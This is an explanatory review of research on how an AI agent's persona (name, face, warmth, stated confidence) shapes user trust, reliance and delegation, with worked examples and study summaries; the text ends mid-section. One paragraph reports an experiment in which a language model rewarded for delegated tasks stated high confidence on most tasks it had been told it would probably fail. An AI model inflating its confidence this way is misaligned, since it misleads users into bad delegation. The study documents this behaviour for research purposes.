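# How an AI Agent's Persona Affects User Trust and Willingness to Delegate

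## What does it mean to trust an agent the right amount?

An AI agent is software that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or a program that manages someone's calendar. Its persona is how it presents itself, including its name, appearance, voice and tone, the confidence it expresses, and how much it adapts to the user. Developers can change nearly all of this without changing what the agent can do. For example, the same model can power a cheerful assistant called Maya, with a photograph, or an unnamed text box, and answer equally accurately in both cases.

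Research on personas measures how an agent's persona affects what people believe about the agent, which of its answers they accept and which tasks they hand over. It draws on human factors (the study of how people work with machines, much of it in cockpits and control rooms), social psychology and recent experiments with chatbots. People can rely on an agent that is wrong too often or reject one that would have done the job well. A persona that makes one of these mistakes rarer can easily make the other more common, so increasing trust isn't a useful goal until we know how reliable the agent is.

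### What a persona consists of

A humanlike cue is any feature of the persona that resembles a person, such as a name, a face, a voice, the word "I" or small talk. Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to the agent, which the user may do in response to a cue. Many people, though, hear a pleasant voice and still think of the agent as a machine. Warmth means friendliness, empathy and praise in the wording. Stated confidence is how certain the agent says it is of its answers, in words ("definitely") or in numbers ("70%"). Personalization changes the content or the manner to fit the individual user. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, such as confirming a user's arithmetic mistake. It often accompanies warmth, but a warm reply can still correct the mistake.

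In a human adviser, these signals usually have some connection to competence; a doctor who hesitates, for example, often has a reason to. Language-based agents can lack this connection. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that such systems can display confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not they have shown any competence at the task.

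The classic explanation for why trust in a machine would depend on its manners comes from Clifford Nass and colleagues, who argued in 1994 that computers are social actors. On this view, people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it, even though they know the machine has no feelings. In one experiment from 1997, participants did more work for a computer that had earlier helped them. In another, they rated a tutoring program with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships than one with a male voice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites a further example, personality matching, in which software that phrased its advice as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones.

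When researchers repeated early experiments some thirty years later, people no longer responded socially to desktop computers, perhaps because they had grown used to them. The effect may well still occur with chatbots that talk, which differ from the desktop computers of the 1990s, but researchers need new evidence for each cue and each kind of agent.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting it wrong

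Lee and See define trust as an attitude: a person expects an agent to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output or letting it act. To connect the two, Lee and See draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust the automation but not rely on it because they have no time to switch it on.

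Users can rely on an agent in two ways. In adoption, the user sees the agent's answer before accepting or rejecting it, as when they read a drafted email before sending it. In delegation, the user lets the agent act without first seeing the output, as when they let it answer the whole inbox. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance to include both adopting a wrong output and delegating when one shouldn't. The difference matters for personas because a user who delegates has no answer to inspect, only a prior opinion of the agent, which the persona helped form. Studies usually measure only one of these forms, though one measured both together in a trivia tournament.

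In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse." They used a third term, "abuse," for managers and designers who automate a function without regard for the people left running it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often teach people to ignore a machine.

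Current writing on AI mostly uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, or delegating a task when the alternative would be better. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, or keeping a task when delegating it would be better.

Automation bias is one well-documented route to over-reliance. People tend to favour an automated suggestion and discount contrary information from elsewhere, even when that information is right. This produces errors of commission, where someone follows a bad instruction, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. Automation bias doesn't require a persona, and pilots have shown it towards engine displays with no name or personality. An experiment in which people over-rely on a friendly agent can therefore show the effect of friendliness only if it compares them with people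 using a plain version of the same agent.

Lee and See call this goal appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, in which a person relies appropriately when they can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A company that judges a persona by how often users accept its suggestions isn't measuring appropriate reliance, because the acceptance rate rises whether the additional suggestions users accept are good or bad.

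### When handing over a task pays

For delegation, "the right amount" has an exact meaning once one puts values on the outcomes. Suppose a task is worth V if it succeeds and costs L if it fails and nobody catches the failure. Working alone, the user succeeds with probability q and spends effort worth c. The agent succeeds with probability p, and letting it act costs the user no effort. Working alone then has an expected value of qV − (1 − q)L − c. Delegating without a check has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)L. Setting one against the other, the user does at least as well by delegating when

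p ≥ q − c/(V + L)

So the agent can be worse than the user by up to c/(V + L), the effort saved divided by what is at stake in the task, and still be worth delegating to.

Suppose a success is worth V = 100, a failure loses L = 300, and a user working alone succeeds with probability q = 0.95 and spends effort worth c = 40. Working alone is then worth 95 − 15 − 40 = 40, and delegating is better if the agent's success rate is above 0.95 − 40/400 = 0.85. A user who believes an agent succeeds 90% of the time will delegate to it. If it actually succeeds 75% of the time, delegating is worth 75 − 75 = 0, and the user loses 40 compared with doing the work. A user who believes an agent succeeds 80% of the time will keep the task. If it actually succeeds 92% of the time, delegating would have been worth 92 − 24 = 68, and the user forgoes 28.

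| Agent's actual success rate | Rate the user believes | User's choice | Value obtained | Value of the better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | Delegate | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.92 | 0.80 | Work alone | 40 | 68 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | Work alone | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In the last row, the user overestimates the agent by nine percentage points, but this does no harm because the believed and actual rates are both below the 0.85 threshold. A mistaken belief does harm only when it puts the user on the wrong side of the threshold, and the amount of harm then depends on how far the agent's actual rate is from the threshold. A persona that slightly raises everyone's opinion of an agent may therefore be harmless on most tasks but do a lot of harm on a few.

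The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the user loses only the reward when the agent fails (L = 0), the threshold falls to 0.55. If an undetected failure causes a loss of 3,900, the threshold rises to 0.94, almost the user's own rate. A user can therefore be right to delegate a restaurant booking to an agent but not a tax return, even though the agent's persona and record are the same in both cases.

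Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derived this rule in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* for people who either accept a classifier's recommendation or solve the problem themselves, with the reward for a correct decision set at 1. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses a special case in which the user always succeeds alone and a failure loses only the reward. Delegation is then worthwhile when the agent's chance of success exceeds 1 − (saving in cost / reward). Bansal and colleagues assume a rational user who takes the AI's confidence as an accurate guide to its reliability. Persona research cannot assume this, because an agent's name or tone of voice can change users' estimate of p, and so their decision to delegate, without changing the true p that determines their results.

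Real users can also delegate a task and then check the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this option. The worker spends effort on verification, catches some share of the agent's errors and redoes the work where they find one. Suppose, in the example above, that checking takes effort equivalent to 10 and catches 80% of errors. Delegating to the agent with a 75% success rate was worth 0 without checking, but is worth 58 with it, more than the 40 from working alone. The value of checking depends on how many errors the agent makes, however. A user who believes this agent is 97% reliable expects a check to gain only about 8, less than the effort it takes, so they skip it and get 0 instead of 58. They also miss the errors that would have shown them their trust was too high.

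In Huang and colleagues' model, the payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so a small change in ability can make the best choice jump from manual work to checked or unchecked delegation. A small change in belief would shift the user's choice just as abruptly, and persona may also influence that belief. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a paper on confirmation in multi-step agent tasks, argues that users' willingness to confirm an agent's steps depends on how reliable they believe the agent to be, and that the agent's framing influences this belief. It also warns that optimistic talk of benchmark scores can lead users to stop checking altogether.

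### The level of trust and the ability to tell right from wrong

The delegation rule treats the agent's reliability as one number. But when users decide whether to adopt an agent's answers, they judge them one at a time, and some are right and others wrong, so a single overall level of trust isn't enough. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, distinguishes between how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones and how willing they are to accept answers in general.

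Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 70 of them right. A user's hit rate is the share of right answers they accept, and their false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they accept. By this measure, under-reliance is one minus the hit rate, and over-reliance is the false-alarm rate. A user who accepts 56 of the 70 right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. A user who accepts 80% of answers at random would, on average, have the same hit rate but accept 24 of the wrong answers, a false-alarm rate of 0.80.

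*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard formulas to people taking AI advice. Discrimination, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is zero for someone who accepts advice at random and grows as the hit rate rises further above the false-alarm rate. Response bias, c (unrelated to the cost c above), is −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is negative for people inclined to accept advice and positive for those inclined to reject it.

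| User | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | d′ | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 56 | 9 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| More trusting | 64 | 15 | 1.37 | −0.68 |
| Better at telling them apart | 64 | 5 | 2.34 | −0.20 |

If a friendly face appears beside every answer the agent gives, it accompanies all 70 right answers and all 30 wrong ones. Any given answer still has a 70% chance of being right, and the face doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong. It can make the user more willing to accept answers in general, which is the move from the first row of the table to the second. The user then accepts eight more right answers and six more wrong ones, with the same discrimination. The face gives the user no basis for reaching the third row. A persona might still affect discrimination indirectly, by making people read more or less carefully, because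 careful reading improves discrimination.

Whether the general shift helps depends on the stakes and on how much the user trusted the agent to begin with. Suppose the values are those from the delegation example, the user does every rejected task alone, and their success doesn't depend on whether the agent was right. Accepting eight more right answers gains the user 60 each, and accepting six more wrong ones loses 340 each, which leaves them 1,560 worse off over the 100 tasks. With L = 0, the same shift leaves them 30 better off. A change in trust helps only people whose trust was wrong in the opposite direction, but a persona shown to everybody reaches both people who trust too much and people who trust too little.

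Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on matters such as skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews, and the data include an example of each situation. In the hotel-review data, where people had to spot fakes, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Simply accepting more advice would have helped them a great deal. In a set of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, and their bias was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination could have helped.

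Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI took its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These figures imply that people were poor at telling good advice from bad (a d′ of only about 0.4) and clearly tended to reject advice of either kind. Since the AI was right in most disagreements, people rejected good advice in roughly 14% of all cases and accepted bad advice in under 3%. The AIs were mainly classifiers that displayed a label or a probability, so the tendency to reject advice may not carry over to chatbots that argue for their answers in conversation, though the difficulty in telling good advice from bad seems more likely to.

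Stated confidence is the part of a persona that can most naturally vary from answer to answer, so it is best placed to help users judge which answers to trust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a mathematical treatment of AI confidence, shows that a less accurate AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can leave a user better off than a more accurate AI whose confidence doesn't. This benefit disappears when stated confidence no longer tracks whether the answers are right. Arghal and colleagues put a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) in a game that rewarded it for every task the user delegated, and told it its true chance of success each time. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, this destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss came from information missing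 from the reports, so even a fully sceptical user could not have recovered it.

Lee and See make a similar distinction for whole systems. They use "calibration" for how closely trust matches what the automation can do, and "resolution" for how finely trust separates more capable automation from less capable. They add "specificity", meaning that trust differs between an agent's functions and changes as its performance does. All three are hard to achieve without help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that when people got no feedback on the answers, a chatbot that had argued for the wrong answer in every earlier conversation still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. A persona also tends to be the same across everything an agent does, so a manner that suits its good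 work on emails will also accompany its bad work on contracts.

How often a person agrees with an AI is a poor measure of whether they trust it the right amount, because they might have given the same answer alone. In most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Counting only the errors a person catches is also a poor measure, because someone who rejects everything catches them all. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and penalising people who "correct" the true ones.

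### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Many studies of personas measure trust only by questionnaire, but reported trust is just a moderate predictor of reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, scores on standard trust scales correlated with following the advice at r = 0.425, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

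Some of the gap between trust and reliance comes from factors other than trust. Lee and See mention workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the automation, and the operator's confidence in their own skill. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a paper on image concerns at work, models a worker who follows the AI whenever its accuracy exceeds their confidence in their own answer. But if an evaluator can see this reliance and penalizes it, the worker keeps some of their own answers even when they believe the AI's are better. Such a worker would report trusting the AI on a questionnaire, even though the log would show them rejecting its answers.

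People also sometimes rely on an AI despite knowing its faults. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, complained of the AI's fabrications, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They thought more highly of human experts, but faced social barriers to approaching them that they didn't face with a chatbot.

People also misjudge how much they rely on automation. In one cockpit study, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, though in interviews they said they would only have reduced it to idle. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) found a milder mismatch among 20 professionals who used a coding agent on a data-science task. Participants rated how involved they usually stay when working with AI, and two researchers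 then rated each session on the same five-level scale. The twelve novices rated their involvement about one level higher, on average, than the researchers did. Seven of them overstated it and none understated it. However, the sample is small, and the task may not have resembled the usual work that participants were describing.

The same study shows that a trust score can reflect how confident people are in their work instead of how good the work is. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand finished more confident in what they had produced (a rank correlation of 0.68), but the study found no significant relation between trust and graders' ratings of the work. Eleven of the fifteen notebooks with a trained model contained a serious hidden flaw, because the agent had built the outcome from the same data that the model used to predict it. None of the eleven participants responsible had noticed.

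Trust scales measure something real, but a score alone can't show whether people trust an agent the right amount because it doesn't account for the agent's record. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such scales, reports that McGrath and colleagues varied how trustworthy a system was and found that both the twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form responded to the change. The short form also predicted people's intention to rely on the system. Suppose a new voice raises average trust in an agent from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. That is an improvement if people had been wrongly ignoring the agent, but it makes things worse if they already believed it too readily. Telling which has happened requires the agent's error rate and a record of which answers people accepted.

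## Do humanlike cues make people trust an agent more?

Giving an agent a name, a face or a conversational manner usually makes people see it as more humanlike, but it increases their trust in only some studies. In one experiment, people believed false health claims more readily when a chatty assistant made them. In a larger experiment across six countries, humanlike design had no overall effect on trust. The studies differ in what they count as trust and in whom they compare. Some compare people who saw different cues, and others compare people who formed different impressions of the agent, whatever cues they saw.

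### False health claims in a conversational style

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked a sample question and sent it to the assistant, which replied with false information. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was (low or high) and how participants could verify the answer. Participants then rated how credible they found it.

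People who received the highly conversational version found the false information more credible. Some of the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

Liao and Sundar explain the effect with the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Users are less likely to think of this rule when a reply is conversational, so they have one less reason to doubt the answer, even though they have no more evidence that it is right. Sundar adds that conversational replies seem tailored to users because they address their exact question.

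Every answer in the experiment was false, so it measured only over-reliance. A conversational style might make people more likely to believe true answers too. Participants only rated the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would act on them, for example by giving up chemotherapy because they believed that ginger treats cancer.

The experiment also tested a remedy. One group had no way to verify the answer, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third group had to press a button that checked the answer for supporting evidence before they could continue, and a fourth could choose whether to press it. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of the fourth group chose to press it.

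When the button was optional, people who already had doubts may have been more likely to press it, so some of the difference may reflect who clicked. The compulsory button avoids this problem. If Huang and colleagues' model of verification is right, people who trust an agent see little point in checking it, so an optional check also misses those who need it most. Every answer here was false, so a check could only count against the assistant. With an agent that is usually right, most checks would confirm the answer and might well raise trust.

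### Humanlike cues and the impression of humanlikeness

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested three cues separately. Its 1,256 participants, mostly in the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and received a concrete recommendation. The chatbot had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, either the name "David" or a bot name with a number, and either a friendly writing style with small talk or a distant, procedural one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the eight possible combinations.

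Writing style had the largest effect on how humanlike the chatbot advisor seemed, raising ratings by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, a borderline result, and the name added almost nothing (0.007). Neither cognitive trust (confidence in the advisor's competence and reliability) nor affective trust (trust based on a feeling that it cares) differed significantly among the eight designs (p = 0.60 and p = 0.28).

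However, participants who found the chatbot more humanlike, whichever design they saw, trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues take this to mean that cues work through the impression they create. But the researchers didn't assign these impressions at random. Someone who enjoys using chatbots may rate one as both more humanlike and more trustworthy, with neither rating causing the other.

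The null result for the designs doesn't rule out that seeming more humanlike increases trust, because the cues had little effect on how humanlike the agent seemed. The most humanlike design scored 0.57 points higher on humanlikeness than the most machine-like one, and each point was associated with 0.22 points more cognitive trust. If that association were entirely causal, switching designs would raise cognitive trust by about 0.12 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. With roughly 157 people per design, the experiment would usually fail to detect a difference that small. Still, the name, photograph and style together can't have had a large effect on trust in this setting.

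The study's main claim is that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. Participants with more cognitive trust did rate following the recommendation as less risky. But among participants with equal trust, those who found the chatbot more humanlike tended to see slightly more risk. How these two associations balanced out depended on how much participants said they knew about finance.

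| Self-rated financial knowledge | Change in perceived risk through cognitive trust | Remaining direct association |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.09 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| High | −0.06 | +0.16 |

The figures are changes in perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, for each additional point of perceived humanlikeness. For people with little knowledge, the reduction through trust was about twice the size of the direct association, which wasn't statistically significant. People who knew more tended to see the advice as riskier when the agent seemed more humanlike. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable users may take a friendly tone in financial advice as a lack of rigour, or even as selling. Across the whole sample, perceived humanlikeness had a slightly positive correlation with perceived risk (0.10), so the reduction applies only to the path through trust, not to the overall relationship.

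*Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (University of Kansas, 2026) reports on a survey of 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlikeness was linked to perceived risk only through enjoyment. The survey did not assign voices at random, so people who already liked their assistant may simply have rated it as more humanlike. If the effect is causal, users' trust is miscalibrated, because a pleasant voice does nothing to protect their recordings.

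Earlier experiments produced mixed results. In 2024, Cohn and colleagues varied the voice and first-person wording of a language-model system. According to Reani and colleagues' summary, people who saw the system as more humanlike thought its information more accurate and worried less about the consequences if it was wrong. In a banking study by Aubel and colleagues, perceived risk didn't steadily rise or fall as the agent's appearance became more human. Kim and McGill found that giving gambling machines human features made people who felt powerless see more risk and people who felt powerful see less.

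### No overall change in trust across six countries

The strongest evidence against a general effect on trust comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran two studies across ten countries. In the first, they asked 1,100 people what makes a chatbot seem human. In the second, they tested whether humanlike design changes trust among 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil.

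In the first study, participants chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. About 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked in an open question what made it seem humanlike or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective, and 23% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. The percentages for the open question are approximate because a language model labeled the answers, and even human coders often disagreed about which labels applied.

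The researchers used these answers to design the second study, which varied two groups of cues. The first group, "design characteristics", covered presentation. The humanlike version of the chatbot had a human emoji and a local name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and gave neutral replies at a steady, quick pace. The second group, "conversational sociability", covered how the chatbot treated the user. In the more sociable version, it was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style. In the less sociable version, it kept to facts and the task. Combining the two groups made four chatbots (a 2×2 design), and about 600 people used each.

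Participants then played a trust game for real money. Each started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to return. Someone who sent 60 points kept 40 and gave the AI 180. They finished with 130 if the AI returned half, and 40 if it returned nothing. Sending points therefore left participants better off only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received. The researchers warned participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points.

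People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists, the researchers also used an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out effects large enough to matter. They set the threshold at 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, and ruled out anything that large in either direction. Given the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.12 standard deviations.

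The same cues did change how people saw and used the chatbot. The most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale of humanlikeness, and people sent it more messages (d = 0.25). But they rated it no more competent or intelligent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this explains the null result, because the cues gave people no reason to believe that the chatbot was better able to help them or shared their goals.

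The trust game resembles delegation because participants handed over points before seeing what the AI would do with them. But it measures whether people expect the agent to be generous, and people can think a chatbot would be selfish with points and still believe the information it gives. The questionnaires partly address this limitation, since they asked whether participants trusted the chatbot and whether they thought its information was correct. The researchers report no overall increase in self-reported trust either.

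The experiment compared degrees of humanlikeness. GPT-4o is sociable by default, so even the plain version conversed fluently, and the results don't show how people would have responded to a much more mechanical agent. The researchers wrote their analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because an upload failed.

### Culture, task and what users prefer

The overall result could hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased users' self-reported trust, their wish to use the chatbot again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but a factual manner reduced all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are more familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

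They describe these country results as exploratory, with good reason. Each country had only about 100 people per chatbot, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.40 standard deviations or larger. The study also made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. Even if the cues had no effect, about five of those comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

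*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption studies, suggests the opposite about Japan. It finds that anthropomorphism influences trust more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and that the relationship weakens as a country's individualism increases. However, the category "Eastern" may hide differences between countries, and people's impressions of an agent can be related to trust even where adding a particular cue has no effect. Culture probably matters, but the evidence doesn't yet show which cues will raise trust in which country.

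In the ten-country study, 76% of users said they would have preferred a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used. Users also write more messages when an agent has humanlike cues, so companies have reasons to add these cues even if trust doesn't change.

Whether people prefer a humanlike agent depends on the task. In Hüholt's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), 113 people watched demonstrations of two versions of an agent and chose one. The humanlike version called itself "I", greeted the user, expressed concern and used emoticons. 63% chose the humanlike version for an agent that gives mental health advice, while 70% chose the plain version for one that controls heating and lighting.

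In a second experiment, Hüholt asked 153 people what mental capacities they would need in a partner for different tasks. They wanted more capacity for feeling in a partner for a mental health problem or a moral question than in one for coding or searching for information (4.14 against 3.36 on a seven-point scale). They wanted almost the same capacity for thinking and planning in both cases (6.13 and 6.14). People who want a more humanlike agent for personal matters therefore don't seem to want a less capable one.

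People may also prefer a humanlike agent for a task without trusting it more on that task. In Hüholt's third experiment, 179 students used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for both kinds of task. They trusted it slightly less in the mental health and moral discussions, even though it used about four times as many emotional and social cues in them. Those cues didn't explain how much capacity for feeling students attributed to it. The model is now old, but the result suggests that users' preferences shouldn't be treated as a measure of trust.

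### Calling the technology a companion, a tool or a machine

People also form impressions of agents from what others tell them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed participants one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as companions with intentions, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as machines and explained how they work. A fourth group watched no video. The videos had the same narrator and visual style, and most of the same basic information.

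In a study of 470 people in four groups, those who saw a video describing language models as companions judged the models the most humanlike and attributed more thought and emotion to them. But they reported the lowest average trust in the models' output, at 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.77 among people who saw a video describing the models as tools.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affected reliance. A new group of 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response to each from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were correct. Separately, half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Theta's responses were the same whichever video people had watched.

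The video made almost no difference to how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, which ranged from 74% of the time after the tool video to 77% after the companion video. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacity to language models, but it didn't make them rely noticeably more on Theta's answers.

The machine video did make people warier of contradictions. Among those who had watched it, agreement with Theta fell from 87% when its response was consistent to 57% when it wasn't, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all groups. This wariness couldn't by itself help people find the right answers in this experiment, because a contradictory response was as likely to have the right answer as a consistent one. It would help with an agent whose contradictions are a sign of error. The result also came from splitting the data by consistency after the main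 comparison had found nothing, so it needs repeating.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating how humanlike people find an agent with the humanlike cues it is given. People who find an agent more humanlike tend to trust it more, as both the financial-advice experiment and the voice-assistant survey suggest. Randomly assigned cues have much weaker effects. The financial chatbot's name, photograph and style didn't measurably change trust, and neither did the larger set of cues in the six-country experiment. Developers control only the cues, so the results for cues are the better guide to how changing a persona will affect trust.

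The results also depend on what each study measured. Liao and Sundar asked whether one particular answer was credible, while Reani and colleagues asked about trust in an advisor. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recorded how much money people would risk, and Chen and colleagues recorded whose answer people gave. In the two studies that measured behaviour as well as beliefs, humanlike cues or descriptions changed how people saw the agent but not how much they relied on it.

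High stakes might make people more sensitive to an agent's manner, or might lead them to ignore it and examine the answer. The positive result came from health advice, while the six-country study that found no effect used casual conversation, which would fit the first possibility. But Reani and colleagues found no direct effect of the cues on trust in financial advice, where mistakes can also be costly. None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the cues and the type of question the same, and most participants had nothing at risk beyond a small bonus.

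Modality (text, voice or a body) also can't explain why conversational health advice raised trust while the six-country chatbots didn't, since both used written chat. Voice and physical presence may still have stronger effects than text. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human-robot interaction that found a robust positive effect of anthropomorphism on trust. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) pooled studies of AI agents more broadly and found stronger effects when the agent acted as a servant rather than a collaborator, and when studies were remote rather than face-to-face. This suggests that humanlike cues can raise trust without physical presence, and that they are likely to do so in an online assistant that takes orders.

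The best explanation for the mixed results is that a humanlike cue raises trust when it makes the agent seem better at the task. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* with 115 people, mostly students. They instructed a chatbot to show different levels of warmth and competence, or of two kinds of empathy. Each participant had 18 exchanges with the chatbot and rated its humanlikeness and their trust in it on seven-point scales.

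| What the researchers raised from minimal to maximal | Change in perceived humanlikeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Not significant | +2.3 |
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +0.5 | Not significant |
| Understanding the user's feelings | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Competence raised trust a great deal without making the chatbot seem more human, while sharing the user's feelings made it seem more human without raising trust. Warmth increased both, but it raised trust only about a quarter as much as competence did. The competence instruction changed the content of the chatbot's answers as well as its manner, so part of the increase in trust was a sensible response to better answers. Each participant also saw many versions in a row, which makes differences easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses only one agent.

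This explanation fits most of the other results. People in the six-country experiment didn't see the humanlike chatbots as more competent, and didn't trust them more. The tool video, which emphasised what language models are good for, produced more trust than the companion video. The health assistant's conversational style suppressed the belief that machines can't make subjective judgements. That belief is a doubt about ability, and it matters for personal advice. The same style should increase trust less for an agent that controls the heating, because few people think that task requires subjective judgement. In financial advice, it might even reduce trust among knowledgeable users if they take friendliness for a lack of rigour.

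Nobody has tested this account directly. An experiment would have to vary a humanlike cue, measure how competent the agent seems, and record which right and wrong answers people accept, both on tasks where users doubt machines and on tasks where they don't. Until then, how human an agent seems is a poor guide to how a humanlike cue will affect over-reliance. The cue's effect on under-reliance is even less certain, because the clearest positive result comes from an assistant that was always wrong.

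## Does a warm or flattering manner make people accept more errors?

Warmth can lead people to accept more errors in two ways. It can make users more willing to agree with the agent, and it can make the agent less accurate, because training a language model to write warmly can also change the content of its answers. Flattery adds to the problem because it often encourages mistakes that users want to believe.

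### The same answers in a warmer tone

In 2004, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller tested whether good manners could make up for poor reliability. They gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid for diagnosing engine faults. The polite version of the aid let users finish what they were doing, while the rude version interrupted and hurried them. People diagnosed faults better with the polite aid, whether its reliability was high or low. They did about as well with a polite, less reliable aid as with a rude, more reliable one, and they trusted the polite aid more. But these manners had a practical benefit that a chatbot's flattery lacks, since an aid that doesn't interrupt leaves people more attention for the task.

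Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested that kind of warmth on 199 people. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong, in random order. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, some participants saw the chatbot answer "Anopheles mosquito" instead of the correct answer, the Champawat tigress.

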